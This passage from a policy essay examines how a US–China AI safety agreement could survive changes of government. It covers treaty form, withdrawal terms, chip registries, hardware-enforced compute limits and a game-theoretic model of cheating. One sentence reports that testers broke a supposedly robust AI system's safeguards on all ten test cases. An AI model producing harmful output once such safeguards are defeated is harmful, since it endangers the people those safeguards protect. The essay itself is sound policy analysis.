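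Such a treaty would be hard to secure. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

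Scher and colleagues outline a staged path to a treaty, which they call hypothetical. It starts with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries then set up secure channels, make yearly confidential disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. The treaty takes effect only after they have tested ways of verifying limits. The September channel resembles part of the second stage. But nothing obliges a government to move from one stage to the next, so one that loses interest can stop early without breaking any promise.

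The United States could take a middle course by using the form Hathaway favored, an agreement that majorities in both houses of Congress approve after it is negotiated. In practice it would need about 60 senators instead of the 67 needed for a treaty, and the approving statute could restrict withdrawal.

### How long the agreement runs

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Members would hold a review conference every three years. A technical body could change definitions and methods quickly, but an Executive Council could veto those changes. The council's first members would be the United States and China. Changing the treaty's articles would require the council's consensus.

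Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke adapted the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they had agreed on any limits. AI develops too fast for that order, so Finke's version sets the limits before the conditions for lifting them are worked out.

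Finke graded several ways to end a limit. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor indicator of whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. A condition based on progress in safety would be more accurate but harder to judge. For example, before ending the limit, members could require a capable model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one open challenge that Finke describes, several testers defeated such a system on all ten test cases within five days.

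An absence of accidents would be easy to observe, but it would show little about how more powerful systems would behave once the limit was gone.

The weak point of Finke's plan is that the agreement ends if talks fail, unless members actively extend it. Any five-year period includes at least one American presidential inauguration, so the decision to extend could easily fall to a government that did not negotiate the agreement. New START expired in that way. A safer arrangement would keep the main promise in force indefinitely and put the numbers in a technical annex that members revise every year or two. If they could not agree on new numbers, the old ones would stay in force.

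The Montreal Protocol's adjustable schedules and the American rider on embryo editing, which Congress renews by habit, both suggest that default renewal works. However, a numerical limit can stay in place after it has stopped making sense. If an AI agreement's annex isn't updated, its fixed computing limit gradually becomes looser, because better training methods allow increasingly capable models with the same amount of computing.

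### Leaving the agreement

Under international law, a country generally has no right to withdraw from a treaty that lacks a withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Finke would leave the clause out if every country able to build advanced AI had joined.

Finke thinks all those countries would probably join, but plans for a more pessimistic case in which some stay out. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice for that case. A country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data center. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members with a longer notice period might be overtaken before they were free to respond. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about seven in ten of the agreements in a sample of 86 that Finke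 cites.

Scher and colleagues want a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving. It would also have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then worked towards superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The researchers say these exit terms go beyond what they readily found in past treaties.

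A government determined to leave an agreement would be unlikely to surrender its chips, and nobody could easily force the United States or China to do so. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program. They mention alternatives that don't need the departing state's cooperation, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. But the United States and China might each worry that the other would switch off its data centers during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

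As a milder penalty, a departing state could lose access to members' markets, new chips and shared findings about dangerous models. The timing of the loss matters as well as its size. In the repeated game between two states, a government left because it stood to gain 15 from open racing and lose only 10 by leaving. Suppose it must give four periods' notice, keeps to the limits during that time and loses the benefits on the day it gives notice. The delayed gain is then worth 15 × 0.9⁴, or about 9.8, which is slightly less than the loss, so it stays. If the benefits ended only on departure, notice would reduce the gain and the loss by the same proportion, and the government would still leave.

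Treaties often also require a departing state to give reasons. Both proposals use the traditional formula of "extraordinary events" that threaten a country's supreme interests. Each government judges for itself whether such events have occurred, so the requirement rarely prevents a withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, with President George W. Bush citing the threat of attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Publishing the reasons at least gives domestic opponents specific claims to dispute.

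### Inspections and chip counts

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². This is much stricter than Biden's 2023 order, which only required reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit. The researchers estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training a new model on that scale.

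To enforce this, members would register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and keep it in a monitored facility. Investigators could find hidden chips through sales records, satellite images and electricity use, since a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips needs about as much power as a small city. Research on better training methods is much harder to monitor, because a few people with ordinary computers can do it. The treaty therefore offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers.

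A member could also ask for an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The treaty would partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own verification, including through their intelligence services.

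Inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see commercial and military secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed FlexHEG as a way around this problem. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would monitor what goes in and out. It could sign a statement that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key so that nobody could use the key to issue false statements. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions might have weaker security and support only simple rules.

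Rival countries would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest an open design, joint oversight of the factories and random checks. If inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Older chips without the device would still need tracking.

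### Rules that several states must sign

In the simplest version of FlexHEG, governments would use the chips only to check one another's compliance. In a stricter version, the chips would also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a set size unless it passed safety tests.

Suppose the United States, China and a bloc of other countries jointly control the rules. Each holds a secret digital key, and the chips accept a new set of rules only if all three have signed it. Every set of rules expires after, say, three months, and a chip locks when its rules expire, so nobody can keep running an old set.

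Without a further provision, any one party could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules when the parties cannot agree on new ones. But two of the three parties could then refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a country could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, but a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit.

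The device suits an agreement that has to outlast the governments that signed it, mainly because a new government could not rewrite the rules on existing chips by itself. To avoid those rules, it would need to produce chips without the device, which would take time and give others a chance to react. According to Aarne and Petrie, no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips in 2025. The same protection makes the rules hard to tighten, because each party can veto a new restriction, so they would tighten only as fast as the party least worried about AI allowed.

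### Why verification alone might fail

Aarne and Petrie tested whether such agreements would hold with a model of two rival blocs. Compliance by both is worth 1 to each. Winning an unrestricted race is worth *W*, and losing is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both, also worth 0, with probability *p*. If there is no catastrophe, the bloc that cheats first wins with probability *q*. Cheating is therefore worth *W*(1 − *p*)*q*, and the agreement holds if this is less than 1, or

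*q* < 1 / [*W*(1 − *p*)].

Fast detection keeps *q* close to one half, because the other bloc can start racing almost at once.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Agreement holds if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The first row uses Aarne and Petrie's main assumptions. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. In the last row, even a 50% chance of winning makes cheating worthwhile, so no inspection system would be fast enough.

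In the model, losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit in the first row would fall from 74% to 61%, because cheating becomes more attractive when defeat is survivable.

Under an agreement that relies only on verification, members keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and could turn all of them to forbidden work the day the agreement broke down. The collapse could be sudden, and the race that followed could be very dangerous. Even immediate detection would come too late if a few hours of such work could give one side a decisive advantage, a possibility Aarne and Petrie thought implausible in 2025.

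On balance they still expect verification to be more stable than rules built into chips, because someone who got around the built-in rules could build up a long lead over rivals still bound by them.

That comparison concerns secret cheating, and it probably reverses for a government that leaves openly. Under verification alone, a new government could announce its departure and start a forbidden training run the same day. Built-in rules would delay the run until the government obtained other chips. Negotiators who worry more about a newly elected government withdrawing than about secret cheating therefore have more reason to accept the risks of built-in rules.

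### Support at home

Measures that slow a country's withdrawal from an agreement are more useful if people in that country want to stay in it. Scher and colleagues propose that each member create or empower an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighboring fields and penalize forbidden work. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and secure funding. A multi-year budget would fund such an agency through at least one hostile budget round, though a legislature can usually take back unspent money.

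Duties on companies can also help an agreement last, but companies may tolerate a rule that no one will defend. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend reports to the government, independent audits and protection for employees who reveal dangers. They calculate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The AI developers that commented did not object to the basic idea, but the proposal still failed after Trump revoked the order behind it.

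Groups that gain from the agreement would have more reason to fight for it. They could include auditors, testing companies and makers of secure chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidize electricity in monitored facilities. They also cite a center founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. The best precedent is DuPont, which supported limits on CFCs once it expected to sell the substitutes. Freitas-Groff's referendum data suggest that most laws last without this kind of support, but few of those laws faced opponents as rich as the leading AI developers. A testing company that depends on those developers for fees may also hesitate to fail their models.

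These anchors depend on an agency being able to resist its own government to some degree. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the objection that Chinese regulators often lack the independence or power to uphold even national law, but argues that competence and outside scrutiny can partly substitute for independence. China's nuclear regulators sit within party-led ministries but work alongside international inspectors. That precedent covers civilian power plants, where China's leaders want foreign confidence, so it shows less about military or frontier AI work that they might prefer to hide.

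A more speculative way to make an agreement last is to build compliance into the AI systems that governments use. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explores agents designed to follow the text of a treaty. A government could probably retrain or replace these agents, so they would at most delay a breach.

### Before or after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the main powers will agree on much until a disaster makes inaction unacceptable. They advise governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and wording in advance, and write the text in modules so that they could choose the parts that fit the crisis. Existing institutions would enforce the agreement.

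The 2016 Kigali Amendment added a group of refrigerants called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to accept it, so they could move relatively quickly once they were. This precedent supports drafting AI safety agreements early, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after a sudden disaster, because no such disaster led to the amendment.

Crises do not reliably lead to lasting rules. The 2008 financial crisis harmed all the major economies, experts could explain its causes, and existing institutions were responsible for dealing with it. Governments responded with the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. COVID-19 did far more damage but led to few lasting international arrangements, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to disputes over its origin, distrust of experts and weak institutions. An AI disaster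 could easily resemble COVID-19, because each government would have someone to blame if one country's model harmed another country.

Waiting for a disaster also depends on the first one being survivable, and support for the resulting rules can fade, as it has in finance. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the knowledge and staff to regulate AI before any crisis, and spend almost without limit on doing so, while imposing only light duties on companies. They reason that nobody can yet say which rules advanced AI will need, and that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. Rules could take the form of "if-then" commitments, which apply only once something specific happens, such as a model passing a test for dangerous skills.

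People who think the danger is close will object that this approach puts off the hardest decision, and that developers can always ask for more evidence. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are politically realistic now, while a treaty banning frontier development won't be in the near future. They also think such a treaty would be a mistake. Their measures would still help the treaty's supporters, because a treaty drafted in advance is of little use to a government that cannot tell whether a company is complying.

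### One agreement and a new president

The table combines the choices into a hypothetical agreement between the United States, China and a bloc of other countries.

| Choice | Terms |
|---|---|
| Legal form | Both houses of Congress approve it; a separate statute requires companies to report and accept audits |
| Duration | No end date; an annex of computing limits comes up for review every year, and old limits continue by default |
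| Exit | Twelve months' notice with public reasons; shared safety findings and new chip supplies stop on notice |
| Verification | Chip registers, inspections, and guarantee processors that enforce the limits on new chips |
| Support at home | A testing agency with three years of funding; licensed private auditors |
| Timing | Officials draft the text early, and governments adopt it after a serious incident |

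Suppose the agreement takes effect under one American president, and two years later a candidate from the other party wins after promising to beat China in AI. The old government put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and valued winning at 1.5. The new one puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and values winning at 2. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement originally held only if a first cheater's chance of winning was below 74%, and the change in the government's views alone lowers that limit to 53%.

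On the first day in office, the president revokes the executive orders that supported the agreement and announces a review. The statute stays in force because repealing it would in practice take 60 votes in the Senate.

Over the next few weeks the president appoints a new head of the testing agency, who stops sending inspectors to American companies. This is the easiest way out of the agreement, as the TikTok law showed, and American courts would probably not prevent it. The agency is still funded and companies are still legally required to report, but some reports arrive late and nobody is fined. Other governments notice because they also get information from foreign inspectors and from the chips themselves.

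In the third month, the rules on the chips are due to expire, and the United States refuses to sign new ones. China and the third bloc extend the old rules. American companies install the extension because their chips would otherwise lock, so the president gains nothing by refusing.

The yearly review of the annex comes in the sixth month, and the Americans demand a computing limit ten times higher. A threat to leave is most useful at this point, and governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave international organizations. The most likely result is a compromise, perhaps a limit three times higher with more testing, that keeps the agreement in force but weakens it.

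If the talks fail, the president gives notice in July. Safety findings and new chip supplies stop at once, and companies that need those chips start to lobby Congress. Opponents sue, arguing that the approving statute restricts withdrawal, but courts may again decline to rule. The notice runs out the following July, four months before the congressional elections, so a slightly longer notice period would have let voters have a say before the withdrawal took effect.

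After the United States leaves the agreement, American companies must still report under the domestic statute, but the limits do not apply to their older chips or to any they can make without the device. China would probably not observe the limits for long if the United States did not. The remaining members could suspend their limits for a fixed time instead of ending the agreement, and Congress could, in its original approval, allow a later president to rejoin without another vote. These measures would not help if a year of unrestricted work produced a permanent lead.

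If the change of leadership came in China instead, the domestic steps would do little to keep the country in the agreement, because the party could redirect the agency, the auditors and the courts together. The agreement would then depend almost entirely on the chips and on what China would lose by leaving.

### The case against lasting rules

All of this assumes that the agreement deserves to survive. Winter and Bullock warn that rules are harder to change than people expect and that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. The frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Had the bill become law, California could have amended it alone, but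 if the same figure had been in the main text of a treaty between China and the United States, both countries would have had to agree to change it.

Their older example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Rules can also do harm even when they work as written. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept dirtier fuels in use and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. A limit on AI that lasted too long could similarly delay medical treatments, and those losses would be hard to see. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

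Strong commitments may also keep countries out. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI more quickly than about most subjects, and therefore to prefer agreements they can leave. If an agreement gives them too little freedom, they may refuse to join or may cheat. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that strict organizations keep their members as well as weak ones do, but this does not rule out Finke's concern, because the governments that feared enforcement most may never have joined.

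The usual proposal is to make the institution permanent and keep its rules flexible. Flexibility and durability conflict most directly over who may change the rules' definitions. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count as frontier models, so that it could respond to a case like DeepSeek without a new law. But a government hostile to the rule could use the same power to narrow the definition until it covered no models, which would draw less attention than repeal.

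One possible compromise is to make rules easy to tighten and slow to loosen. Aarne and Petrie describe a different approach for use after a major accident, in which the first rules are very strict and later changes can only relax them. The better choice depends on which mistakes governments could correct later. They can lift an excessive limit after losing some benefits, but they may not be able to undo the release of a system that nobody controls. Someone who thinks such a disaster is very unlikely has little reason to accept a rule that is slow to loosen, and would probably prefer one that expires.
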